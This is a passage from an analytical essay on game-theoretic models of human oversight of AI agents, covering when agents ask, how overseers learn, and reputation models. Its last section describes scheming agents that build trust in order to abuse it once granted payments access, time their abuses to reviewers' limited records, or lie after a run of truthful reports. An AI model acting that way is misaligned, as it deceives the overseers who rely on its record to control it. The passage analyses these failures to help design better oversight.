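The comparison with perpetual play is a more serious problem, because a robot that plays in round one doesn't have to keep playing. Suppose the robot retrieves an item from an unsound shelf. If the stack topples or the item drops, the operator knows the shelf is unsound, because neither happens with a sound one. The only other possible outcome is a normal pick with some instability later. That is twice as likely from an unsound shelf as from a sound one (10% against 5%), so it doubles her odds that the shelf is unsound and raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.46, above her threshold of 0.34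 for stepping in. Every possible outcome therefore makes her ready to step in by round two, whether or not the robot asked in round one.

In the warehouse example, asking in the first round therefore has no benefit. A robot that plays once and then asks in every later round gains 6,080 over perpetual play, 100 more than one that asks from the start. Tong notes that the passive-learning bounds don't apply to this example, because an outcome that is impossible under one hypothesis makes the log-odds infinite. Tong leaves open how the two routes compare in general.

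Asking early is more valuable when outcomes provide weaker evidence. In the example of the executive and the faulty coding agent, if each ask reduces her payoff by 0.1 and b is 0.5, then from the second day asking would be worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.45 a day more than playing. Passive learning takes about 34 days on average, so asking from the first day would gain about 15 over waiting to learn from incidents, ignoring discounting.

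The asking does have to be selective. Suppose a sound agent also asked on one day in ten, perhaps because some changes require approval. Ignoring any evidence from the day's outcome, the executive's first ask would multiply her odds by 10 and raise her belief from 0.05 to just under 0.345, slightly below the threshold. A second ask the next day would raise it to 0.84. Some unnecessary asking therefore delays her response by about a day but doesn't prevent it, as long as the fault persists.

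One strange thing about the one-round delay is that the overseer draws the right conclusion from an ask as soon as she sees it, but doesn't work out beforehand what an ask would mean. If she did, she would be willing to oversee from the start, and Tong points out that the delay would disappear. The assumption fits an organisation better than a person. For example, a company might set its approval policy on Mondays and read the agent's warnings on Fridays. The delay then allows one round of harm, which is tolerable if the harm is a login bug but not if it is an accident that can happen only once.

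### When each proposal has its own fault

Both routes depend on the fault persisting, so that what the operator learns about today's retrieval also applies to tomorrow's. That assumption fits a defect in the agent itself, or a shelf that nobody repairs, better than it fits the authentication rewrite, where the race condition belongs to one proposal and the agent will propose something else next week.

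Suppose instead that the robot goes to a different shelf each round, that 30% of shelves are unsound, and that the operator knows this. After a stack falls, she knows that shelf was unsound, but she still puts the probability that the next one is unsound at 0.30. She therefore expects +49 from the next shelf and trusts the robot. The robot knows she will, so it plays. The loss of 96 from the one-round game recurs in every round, and at γ = 0.95 it adds up to 96 / 0.05 = 1,920. If anything, this is an underestimate, because a robot whose asks were taken seriously would learn from the first answer which type of operator it had, and could stop asking one who didn't mind. Measured against that robot, the loss is about 2,175.

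More experience doesn't help her, because her belief about the rate is already correct. If she had to learn the rate from accidents, her estimate would settle at 30% after enough outcomes. That is below her threshold, so she would end up in the avoidable-harm region and stay there.

Responding late to asks also fails. If the robot asks about an unsound shelf, the overseer realises the problem only after the retrieval, and by the next round the robot is at another shelf. An ask helps only if the overseer takes it into account in the same round.

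She could still learn the more general lesson of what the robot's asks mean. If it kept asking only about unsound shelves, a toppled stack or a dropped item would follow nine asks in ten, and she might eventually notice. But the team would lose 100 on each of these asks while she was still ignoring them, and a robot that considers only the current round would never start asking this way. Tong's model doesn't include this kind of learning, because its overseer either knows the protocol or treats asks as uninformative in that round.

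Real agents presumably fall between the two cases, with some risk that persists across an agent's proposals and some that is specific to each one. Passive learning can reveal only the persistent part. An executive may well discover this way that her agent is careless with databases, but not which of tomorrow's changes to stop. Tong's result that the failure corrects itself is therefore less reassuring for an agent that does varied work.

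### Rejecting a safe AI for ever

In the cases so far, the overseer trusted the AI too much, but she kept learning because its proposals went ahead even without her approval. If every proposal needs her approval, she is no longer guaranteed to keep learning and can end up trusting the AI too little.

Suppose the warehouse stops the robot from playing, so that every retrieval needs the operator's approval. Rejecting one is worth zero and shows her nothing about what would have happened. The shelf stays the same from round to round again, and approval itself is free. The operator is type 1 and slightly more pessimistic than before, with q at 0.40. She expects

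0.60 × 430 − 0.40 × 840 = 258 − 336 = −78

and so she rejects the retrieval. Nothing happens, so she has learned nothing by the next round, when she makes the same calculation and rejects it again. If the shelf is sound, she gives up 430 a round for ever, which is worth 8,600 at γ = 0.95.

A single trial would probably settle the matter. With a sound shelf, 95% of retrievals are faster than normal, and an unsound shelf never produces such a result, so one fast pick would prove the shelf sound and she could approve every retrieval after it. Counting only that benefit, a trial is worth

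−78 + 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 8,600 ≈ 4,579

The first 0.95 is the discount factor, 0.60 is the chance that the shelf is sound, and the second 0.95 is the chance of a fast pick if the shelf is sound. The true value is at least this high, because she could try again after an ambiguous result. By the same calculation, a trial is worthwhile unless she puts the chance of an unsound shelf above about 91%.

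Her only mistake here is ignoring future rounds. The robot needs approval for everything, so its requests carry no information that she could overlook.

In the coding agent example, even a trusting overseer can end up here. The executive who starts at q = 0.05 approves every change at first. But the 6% of sound agents that have an unlucky run would now push her belief past q* and never get another chance, because the clean days that used to bring it back down no longer occur. Each of those agents would have been worth 0.58 a day.

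Machine-learning researchers call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to eat it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) gives lending and hiring as examples. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Related work calls the missing outcomes "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses bail as an example, where judges observe reoffending only among the defendants they release. Similarly, an overseer who consults the record of approved proposals can't see how the rejected ones would have turned out.

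*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) shows that when future rewards are discounted, the problem is one of optimal stopping and the best policy is a threshold rule. The decision-maker accepts until the evidence is bad enough, then stops for good because rejection produces no further evidence. So permanent rejection isn't always an error, and even the forward-looking overseer permanently rejects some safe agents. But her threshold is much more lenient (at least 0.91 in the warehouse, against 0.34 for the myopic rule).

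The arithmetic assumes that the information gained is worth a toppled stack, and a manager with people in the aisle might reasonably disagree. She may not have to make that trade, though. In most models of apple tasting, the learner has to judge whatever case arrives. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) instead lets the learner choose the case, on the grounds that nobody at a market is forced to buy a particular apple. An operator who could choose cases could first approve a retrieval when the aisle is empty, as long as she could learn something about the other retrievals from the result.

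### Why bad impressions last longer than good ones

Psychologists and organisation theorists call a milder version of this trap the hot stove effect. Someone who underrates an option avoids it and so doesn't discover the mistake, whereas someone who overrates it keeps choosing it and finds out. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) proposed this effect as a reason why people and organisations can seem averse to risk.

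The effect occurs even without complete avoidance. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If the two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Ten new results dilute a good first impression, but only one dilutes a bad first impression, so bad impressions have more influence on her final average. That average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero in about 59% of cases.

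This can happen even to careful Bayesians, who give less weight to small samples. Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of them still end up below the prior average, balanced by a minority who end up well above it. An executive who gives an agent less work after a bad first week is therefore more likely than not to underrate it, even if she handles the evidence perfectly.

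A study of trust between people in Psychological Science provides some experimental support for this. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. On the whole, they underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned what every stranger would have done became less cynical than those who learned only about the people they had trusted. For AI oversight, this suggests showing the overseer what rejected proposals would have done, where a test environment can reveal it.

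*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) finds a similar pattern in a model of hiring. Unprejudiced firms that each make one short-sighted decision can fall into "perpetual underestimation" of a minority group. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

### Does looking a few rounds ahead help?

How often short-sighted choosers get stuck depends on how good the first option looks. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, consider people who arrive one at a time, see all earlier results and choose whichever of two options looks better to them. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one option starts with a higher expected payoff. If everyone shares a correct prior, the probability that nobody ever tries the other option is at least the initial gap between the two expected payoffs.

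The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's estimate of the gap, averaged over all possible histories, stays at its starting value. In any history where somebody tries the second option, the estimate must have fallen to zero or below by then. The histories where nobody tries it must therefore account for at least the whole starting value. Since the gap is never more than 1, the combined probability of those histories must be at least the starting estimate.

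The overseer whose approval is needed for everything is in a worse position than people in the two-option model, who may try the alternative when their preferred option does worse than they expected. Rejection always yields exactly zero, so once she prefers it, no bad result will prompt her to switch and she is certain to stay with it.

The 2023 paper also finds that a small share of optimists can undo much of the harm, because they try the neglected option and everyone else sees the results. In a company where several reviewers share records, one reviewer who gives new agents the benefit of the doubt could have the same effect.

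Planning ahead is the more obvious remedy, and in the warehouse a little is enough. An operator at q = 0.40 who considers just two rounds would approve a trial, because she would expect to lose 78 on it but gain about 233 in the next round by using what she learned from the retrieval.

The coding agent is a harder case. With q at 0.40 and approval required, the executive expects −0.09 from the first change. One clean day lowers q only to 0.38, and she needs three in a row before approving looks worthwhile on its own. Her best plan is to approve until the first incident and then stop. Without discounting, this plan's expected value is slightly negative over seven days and positive over eight. She would therefore approve the first change if she planned eight days ahead, but with a seven-day horizon she would reject even a sound agent for ever.

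*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that no fixed planning horizon removes the problem in general. Each person in the model makes several decisions in a row, which gives them a reason to experiment early on. People can also skip a round for a payoff of zero, much as an overseer can reject a proposal. One of the paper's motivating examples is users who repeatedly work with an AI and share their experiences. As long as each choice deducts a small enough amount from the payoff, people still have a positive probability of abandoning the better option after a few tries. An unlucky start can make that option look so bad that even a run of successes within one person's horizon wouldn't make it look worth choosing.

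The probability may be tiny, however. The lower bound that Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins prove shrinks exponentially as the horizon gets longer, and they leave open how fast the true probability falls.

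## How forward-looking policies are analysed when human and AI share a goal

Planning ahead is harder to analyse when two players do it together and each knows something the other doesn't. The value of an ask today depends on how the operator will respond to later asks. Her response depends on what she thinks an ask means, and that depends on the robot's rule for asking. If the players share a payoff, a standard way to handle this circularity is to analyse the game as if one person chose for both.

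### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, set out this idea for engineering systems such as sensor networks and smart grids, where several controllers pursue one goal with different data. It is known as the common-information approach. (*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) credits the three with the general method and lists earlier variants for particular patterns of sharing, such as sharing with a delay.)

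The imagined coordinator sees only what every player knows. In the warehouse, that means when the robot has asked, how the operator answered and how past retrievals turned out. The coordinator gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action, because it can't tell the robot when to ask without knowing whether the shelf is unsound, which only the robot knows. The robot's rule might be "ask if the shelf is unsound, otherwise play", and the operator's might be "if you are type 1, stop whatever the robot asks about, otherwise trust".

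The players don't need a real coordinator. The coordinator uses only public information, so each player can work out both rules and follow their own. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the players can achieve exactly what the coordinator can. When several solutions are equally good, though, the players must agree on one. For example, if a red light and a green light would work equally well as a warning, both players must know which one means danger.

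The coordinator's problem is easier because it has a single decision-maker. Suppose the robot and the operator can both see whether the warehouse is busy, and each also has one private yes-or-no fact and two possible actions. Each player then faces four situations and has 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat busy and quiet periods separately. In each there are only four rules per player, so there are 16 pairs, or 32 in total. (The counts come from an abstract example in Nayyar and colleagues' paper.)

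A designer could instead improve one player's rule at a time, holding the other fixed, until changing either rule alone no longer helps. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this generally doesn't find the best joint strategy. In the warehouse example, it can stop at the bad equilibrium, "never ask, always trust". The coordinator avoids this by changing both rules at once.

### What a round is worth

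Tong uses the same device for the oversight game. Everything useful in the public record reduces to a public belief, which in the warehouse consists of two numbers, b and q. The best total payoff from any pair of beliefs satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision as its payoff now plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

V(b, q) = max { E[payoff this round] + γ · E[V(b′, q′)] }

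The maximum is over pairs of rules, one for each player, and b′ and q′ are the beliefs after the round. An overseer who is myopic about time ignores the second term.

The harm belief q changes with the robot's choice and the outcome of the retrieval, but the preference belief b changes only with what the operator does when the robot asks. The robot can see that a stack has toppled but not how much she minded, and if it plays, it doesn't learn whether she was willing to oversee.

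The future term can be split accordingly:

γ · E[V(b′, q′)] = γ · V(b, q) + γ · E[V(b, q′) − V(b, q)] + γ · E[V(b′, q′) − V(b, q′)]

The table gives each part for the warehouse, as a gain over a robot that always plays. It assumes that the same shelf comes up every round, that the robot asks only if the shelf is unsound, and that a type 1 operator stops whatever it asks about. A robot that gets trust as an answer stops asking. (The split and the figures are worked out here from Tong's payoffs.)

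| Part of the value | Gain at b = 0.5, q = 0.30, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Payoff this round | 96 |
| Value of the next round if nobody learns anything | 2,094.75 |
| What the ask and the outcome teach about the shelf | 0 |
| What her answer teaches about her values | 14.25 |
| Total | 2,205 |

To check the total, suppose the shelf is unsound. With a type 1 operator, each ask saves 840, less 100 for asking, so the team gains 740 a round, or 740 / 0.05 = 14,800 over all rounds. With a type 0 operator, the team loses 100 once. The average of the two outcomes is 7,350. The shelf has a 30% chance of being unsound, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 7,350 = 2,205.

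The result is zero because the robot already knows the state of the shelf and tells the operator whenever it matters. She could learn a lot from accidents in the repeated game, but that knowledge would help her only if she ignored or never received a warning.

Learning the operator's type helps the robot because, if she is type 0, it can avoid wasting another 100 by asking her again. An unsound shelf and a type 0 operator coincide 15% of the time, so the expected saving is 15, or 14.25 after discounting.

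### Four policies for an unsound shelf

The coordinator's solution can serve as a benchmark for less capable teams. The next table compares four policies when the shelf is unsound, again with γ = 0.95 and b = 0.5. In the first three, the operator responds one round late, as in Tong's repeated game, but in the last she considers what an ask means in the same round.

| Policy | Gain with type 1 | Gain with type 0 | Average gain over perpetual play |
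|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for ever, delayed response | 13,960 | −2,000 | 5,980 |
| Ask from the start, but stop if she trusts in round two | 13,960 | −195 | 6,882.5 |
| Play once, then ask, and stop if she trusts | 14,060 | −95 | 6,982.5 |
| Ask from the start, same-round response, stop if she trusts | 14,800 | −100 | 7,350 |

With a type 1 operator who responds late, the savings of 740 begin in round two and are worth 740 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 14,060. Also asking in round one reduces that to 13,960. With a type 0 operator, asking in every round wastes 100 / 0.05 = 2,000.

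The biggest improvement, 902.5, comes from the robot acting on the operator's answer. It has to wait for a later answer than the one in round one, when she trusts whatever her type. A robot that gave up in round one would abandon the type 1 operators just before they became ready to help.

Skipping the first ask adds 100 because the first retrieval is enough to make the human ready to respond. The robot that asks forever gained the same amount from skipping it.

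The last step, to a same-round response, adds 367.5. With type 1, the team avoids one more harmful retrieval and saves a net 740. With type 0, it wastes its 100 a round earlier, which raises the discounted waste by 5. The gain is half the difference between 740 and 5.

No policy can gain more than 7,350 here. If the robot knew the operator's type from the start, the gain would be 7,400. It can learn the type only by asking, and the first question wastes 100 half the time, so the expected waste is 50. Asking later would not help, because it would delay the savings as well as the waste, and the savings are far larger.

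To achieve this, the operator only needs to commit beforehand to stopping whatever the robot asks about. She doesn't need to react faster. A company can make this commitment when it sets its approval policy, provided it has already worked out what a request will mean.

### Which kind of foresight closes the gap

Suppose the operator is very patient but thinks that asks are unrelated to the shelf. At q = 0.30, she expects to give up 49 by stopping a retrieval. Patience would be a reason to stop it only if stopping it led to a gain later.

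Stopping a retrieval wouldn't teach her anything, because a stopped retrieval has no outcome. It would show the robot that she minds falls, and the robot could then choose its asks better. But she doesn't believe that asks carry any information about shelves, so she sees no value in better-chosen asks. She therefore has no reason to intervene at any belief up to q*, whatever the discount factor. Patience could make her more lenient, because she learns something by letting a retrieval run. When every retrieval needed approval, looking ahead raised her threshold from 0.34 to at least 0.91.

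Now suppose she thinks only about the current round but understands what an ask means. She stops the unsound retrieval, and the team gets the full one-round gain of 96. A robot that also considers only the current round would ask, because b = 0.5 is well above the one-round threshold of 0.12. Her answer then reveals her type, and the robot continues or stops asking accordingly. They reach the 7,350 that the coordinator would achieve, without any planning.

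An overseer's ability to interpret asks matters most in varied work, where a fault doesn't last from one round to the next. If each round brings a new shelf, an operator who ignores asks loses the entire gain, which was about 2,175 in the earlier calculation. If the same shelf comes up every round, she loses only 367.5 of the possible 7,350, or 5%, because the first retrieval gives her the evidence she needs.

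Looking ahead does matter when the robot thinks that few operators mind. Suppose b is 0.05. Asking about an unsound shelf then has an expected payoff this round of 0.05 × 840 − 100 = −58, so a robot that considers only this round does not ask. But one operator in 20 will stop the retrieval, and each later ask to such an operator is worth 740. The chance of those later gains is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × 14,800 = 703 now. Asking is therefore worth 703 − 58 = 645 overall, so a robot that looks ahead asks.

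With a same-round response, the same reasoning gives a general rule for a fault that persists. The robot should ask when

b > (1 − γ) · c_ask / (−f1H − c_ov − γ · c_ask)

In the warehouse, the threshold is 5 / 745, or about 0.0067. So a forward-looking robot asks even if only one operator in 149 minds, whereas a one-round robot asks only if about one in eight do. Tong's own threshold for the repeated game, 0.125, is much higher, mainly because the robot in Tong's game never stops asking a type 0 operator.

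The figure of 0.0067 assumes that the same shelf keeps coming up forever and that the operator answers the first request sincerely. With few rounds left, the threshold moves back towards 0.12. If an operator who minds clicks "approve" without reading, she would look like type 0, and the robot would permanently stop warning her. A robot that isn't sure she read the request should probably ask more than once before it stops warning her.

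In this case, it is the robot's patience that helps. The operator's patience matters in other cases, such as that of the executive who let a bug through and so missed the chance to show her agent that she cared about reliability.

### Why the best joint plan can involve less deference

In the warehouse, the best plan has the robot ask its overseer only about unsound shelves, and stop asking once it knows that she doesn't mind. This well-coordinated robot consults her more often than in the myopic outcome, but much less often than a robot that asks about everything.

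Asking is expensive in the warehouse, but the same thing can happen when it is free. The file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, in which the user knows her system version and the assistant knows the type of code, is a case. These are its payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Always waiting yields an average payoff of 1. Running legacy code without waiting adds the +3 and raises the average to 7/4, the best the human and AI can do without communicating.

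Ideally, the players would run only the code that suits the system, for an average payoff of 2. Neither can do this alone, because each knows only half of what determines the payoff. If the assistant could tell the user the type of code, she could make every decision herself and reach 2, so always waiting would again be an optimal policy.

Garber and colleagues prove this more generally. If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, an optimal plan can leave every decision to the better-informed player. An assistant can therefore always wait and let the user decide if the user is fully informed, as in the original off-switch game, or if the assistant can report everything it has seen.

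Partial improvements are less predictable. Garber and colleagues change the example to have three versions of the operating system and two new types of code, and make all six combinations equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the user can see only the first digit of the version. She refuses if the version starts with 1 and approves if it is 2.0, and the assistant does best by always waiting. The average payoff is 1.

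If she can see the full version number, she can approve on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is right for code B. But she can't see the type of code, so she has to give the same answers for code A, where she would be wrong to refuse the +1 on 1.0 and to approve the −2 on 1.1. The assistant should therefore run code A without consulting her, which gives a total of 2 across the three versions instead of 1. It still waits for her decision on code B, and the overall average rises to 4/3.

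So better information for the user raises the payoff and reduces deference. The payoff can never fall when the players use an optimal plan, because they could always ignore the new information. Giving the assistant less information doesn't reliably make it defer more either, as another of Garber and colleagues' examples shows. An assistant that can tell few, some and many bugs apart acts alone only when there are many, but one that can't tell some from many acts alone in both cases.

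### When a limited message replaces a consultation

Garber and colleagues argue that letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference if the messages are limited, even though the user then learns more about what the assistant knows. With the payoffs they print for this result, however, always waiting is still tied for optimal. Raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5 restores the result. The table shows the corrected example, rescaled so that all 12 combinations are equally likely.

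| What the user sees | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| **Situation 2** | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| **Situation 3** | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| **Situation 4** | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, an assistant that always waits gets a total of 30, because the user approves only in situation 4. Running code 3 without asking would lower the total to 29.5, so the assistant always waits.

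Now suppose the assistant can attach one of two labels to each request. It does best to use one label for code 1 and the other for code 2. The user can then approve code 1 in situations 1 and 4, and code 2 in situations 2 and 4, which earns 15 for each code. The assistant runs code 3 itself, which adds 9.5 and brings the total to 39.5. If it also waited for approval of code 3, that code would have to share a label with code 1 or code 2. The user couldn't tell which of the two was being requested, and the total would be 39.

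The two labels are most valuable for the two codes where a mistake is serious, so the milder third code gets none. Garber and colleagues build their example so that this third code can make up almost all cases, and the assistant then switches from always consulting the user to hardly ever doing so. With a third label, it could report every code, and always consulting the user would be optimal again. This suggests that adding a two-level risk flag to a real interface could lead an agent to stop consulting the user about routine work, even though the flag makes the remaining requests more useful.

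Whether less deference in an optimal plan is bad depends on how far one trusts the payoff function. If the function captures everything the user cares about, less deference is just efficient division of labour. Garber and colleagues argue that most payoff functions can't express all of a person's preferences, so a plan that maximises the payoff may still be undesirable. A designer might therefore accept a lower modelled payoff in return for more chances to stop the AI. The loss can be calculated from the models. In the file-deletion game, the payoff would fall by 0.75, from 7/4 to 1.

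### What nobody has solved

Tong leaves three problems open, and no later paper appears to have solved them. One is the best policy over many rounds when the players can use both outcomes and asks. For a single persistent proposal and a same-round response, the best policy is a threshold on b, as argued above. Tong's full game is harder because the context can change every round while the hidden types stay fixed. The robot might have to choose between asking about a minor proposal now and waiting for one where the answer matters more. It isn't known whether a simple threshold is still the best policy in that game.

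The second problem arises when the two hidden facts are related. Suppose, as before, that half of all operators are type 1 but only 10% of those with unsound shelves are. A toppled stack would then lower the public belief that the operator minds falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Outcomes would be evidence about her values as well as the shelf, so the Bellman equation would no longer split as before. Looking ahead can also reverse the earlier advice for this case. A robot that considers only one round shouldn't ask at a belief of 0.1, but one that looks ahead should if the shelf is persistent and the response comes in the same round, because 0.1 is far above the threshold of 0.0067.

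The third is a physical world that changes with the players' actions. A toppled stack may block the aisle for days, which affects the next proposals and the chances to correct them. Nayyar and colleagues' method allows for a changing state, so one can write a Bellman equation for this game. Solving it is difficult because asking would change the physical state, the beliefs and the later opportunities for oversight all at once. Tong expects no simple formula for the result.

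The coordinator method also requires shared information to accumulate. Nayyar and colleagues need this condition because the update from one public belief to the next fails if some of that information is lost. An oversight team could break the condition by deleting old approvals, or by replacing the overseer without telling her successor how the agent has used its requests.

Even with a perfect record, the computation soon becomes very large. The warehouse has two kinds of shelf and two kinds of operator, which gives only 16 pairs of rules to compare at each public belief. With ten kinds of fault and ten kinds of operator, there would be 2²⁰ pairs, or about a million. The public belief would consist of 99 separate probabilities instead of two, and the coordinator would need the best pair of rules for every combination of them. Splitting the problem by public information doesn't reduce the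 part of the computation that comes from private information.

Even a one-round off-switch game can be hard to solve. Garber and colleagues prove this by translating maximum cut, a well-known hard problem, into such a game. Maximum cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, the human and the assistant each see one point. They gain if the action runs when their points are linked, and lose heavily if it runs when both see the same point. The human therefore approves when she sees a point in one set, and the assistant waits for her decision when it sees a point in a separate set. Finding the best pair of rules for the two players means finding the best division of the network.

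Repetition makes the general problem even harder. Garber and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Bernstein and others about teams whose members observe different things and act over many rounds. Deciding whether such a team can reach a given payoff is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP, which no algorithm can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Oversight games have more structure than the general case, so some, like the warehouse, will be easier. For larger games, designers will probably have to settle for rules that are good enough and test them by simulation.

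## Repeated games in which the AI's side has its own interests

All the policies so far assume that the robot shares the operator's goals. But the robot's supplier might charge per pick, or training might have given an AI aims that nobody intended.

An ask is harder to believe when the robot's side has its own interests. Under Tong's shared payoff, a robot with a sound shelf could only lose by asking, so the operator could infer from an ask that the shelf was unsound. Now suppose the robot serves a supplier who earns 150 from every retrieval and pays for none of the damage. The robot does best to play on unsound shelves, so the operator never hears about them. If looking careful wins the supplier a longer contract, the robot might also ask about a few sound shelves, even at a cost of 100 each. The operator could then infer from an ask that the shelf is sound.

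A clean record is also weaker evidence. In the earlier coding example, where a faulty agent caused more incidents than a sound one, 30 clean days would lower the executive's harm belief from 5% to about 0.4%. But an agent waiting for a better opportunity can behave exactly like a sound one, so her belief that she has such an agent should still be 5% after 30 or even 300 clean days.

When the AI has its own interests, checking is also useful because the prospect of a check can change what the AI does. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cutting a corner unnoticed and loses future work worth 90 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer checks with probability p, cutting the corner has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is negative once p is above 10%. Checks above that rate may never find anything because they deter the agent, so an overseer who judged them by what they found would wrongly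 conclude that they were useless.

### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, but Sobel also describes situations in which the person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

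Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent earns 1 a round for honest work and can abuse its position once before the overseer drops it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, working honestly forever is worth 20, so the agent does better to stay honest if an abuse would gain it 15. Now suppose the agent starts on minor jobs, where an abuse would gain it only 5. After 50 clean rounds, the overseer gives it access to the payments system, where an abuse would gain it 200. At the start, the plan of working honestly for 50 rounds and then abusing the access is worth about 34, so the agent stays honest until it has the access and then abuses it.

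A longer probation would only postpone the abuse, because 200 will still be more than 20 when the probation ends. The overseer would do better to limit what the agent can gain from a single abuse, for example by capping the payments it can make without a second approval.

If a repeated game has a known end and everyone knows that the agent is selfish, the agent can't build a reputation. The overseer won't trust it in the last round, so it has no reputation to protect in the round before, and she won't trust it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) re-examined a finite game with this problem and found that a small doubt about the players' payoffs is enough to let reputations form. If the agent might be honest, a selfish one has a reason to imitate an honest one.

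Many of these models replace the single overseer with a series of short-lived players, who are myopic about time in the strictest sense because each cares only about their own round. A company that rotates its reviewers every month is in a similar position, since each reviewer has little reason to go through old records to help the next one.

In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, Liu (2011) studies customers of this kind who must pay to see a firm's past behaviour. Only the firm knows whether it is good or opportunistic. An opportunistic firm builds its reputation until even the customers who look furthest back can't see its past abuses, then exploits the customers who trust it and starts rebuilding. A working paper also called *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* finds that every equilibrium has this cycle in a wide class of reputation games. If no reviewer ever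 reads more than the last 20 approvals, for instance, an agent that did something terrible 21 approvals ago looks the same as one that never did. A permanent one-page list of incidents would help because reviewers could check old incidents as easily as recent ones.

An agent can also have a reputation for describing its actions truthfully, separate from its reputation for acting well. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player who announces an intended action to a series of short-run opponents before anyone acts. An overseer could keep a record of an agent's honesty by comparing what the agent said each change would do with what the change did. This record would have the same weakness, since an agent can be truthful about 50 small changes so that it is believed when it lies about a large one.

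### Trust as less checking

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a decision to check the other player's actions less often. In its model, players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. Each player gets R = 1 if both cooperate and P = 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 2 and the cooperator gets S = −1. Each check reduces the checking player's payoff by ε.

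Besides players who always cooperate or always defect, there are three strategies:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it has to check every round.
- The trust-based cooperator plays tit-for-tat until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a threshold θ. After that it cooperates and checks only with probability p. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.
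- The trust-based defector behaves well until the threshold and then defects every time.

When a trust-based cooperator meets a trust-based defector, the defections go unnoticed for an average of

K = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

rounds, where r is the total number of rounds. The cooperator's expected total payoff is

θ(R − ε) + K · S + (r − θ − K)(P − ε)

and the defector's, since P is zero, is θ(R − ε) + K · T. With 50 rounds, θ = 3, p = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, K is 4. The cooperator ends up with −12.5 and the defector with 10.25, but two trust-based cooperators would each have earned about 46. Cheating isn't worthwhile against someone who still checks a quarter of the time. If p were 0.01, K would rise to about 38 and the defector would earn about 78, against about 49 for honest cooperation.

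Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players mostly copy others who are doing well and occasionally try a strategy at random. They measure how much of the time each strategy dominates the population. When checking lowers a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3, the trust-based cooperator is the most common strategy, tied with tit-for-tat if checking doesn't lower the payoff at all. When checking lowers the payoff by a very large amount, players who always defect take over.

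An intermediate checking rate is usually best, because frequent checks waste money on honest partners and rare checks give defectors more time to exploit trust. Adding trust-based strategies lowers total cooperation when checks are cheap and trusting players rarely use them.

The trust-based defector does best when the relationship is short and the stakes are high. When games average 20 rounds and all payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, it is by far the most common strategy. In longer relationships, the gains from cooperation can make up for the early losses, and the trust-based cooperator recovers. An agent's good record on routine work is therefore a weak reason to stop checking it just before a short, critical job.

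Han and colleagues assume that the defector knows exactly when trust begins, which makes things hard for the cooperator. They point out that a real defector might have to spend resources to find this out, and that users shouldn't make it easy.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games. In a Stag Hunt, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. In a Snowdrift game, each player would rather leave the work to the other but will do it if the other doesn't. Trust-based strategies raise cooperation most when defecting is very tempting. They make little difference in the Stag Hunt, where players who always cooperate can do well without checking anyone.

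This changes when players sometimes defect by accident. Two tit-for-tat players can fall into long retaliation after one slip, while a trust-based cooperator misses many of the slips. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based strategies help most when players make errors 2–3% of the time. But lowering the later checking rate from 0.25 to 0.04 reduces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and raises it in the other two games. Relaxed oversight therefore suits an AI that makes honest mistakes better than one that has a lot to gain from cheating.

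Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector to AI scheming, where a system appears aligned during training but pursues other goals once people stop watching closely. The comparison is apt, but these models describe oversight poorly because the humans and machines in them have the same options and payoffs.

### Users and AI developers

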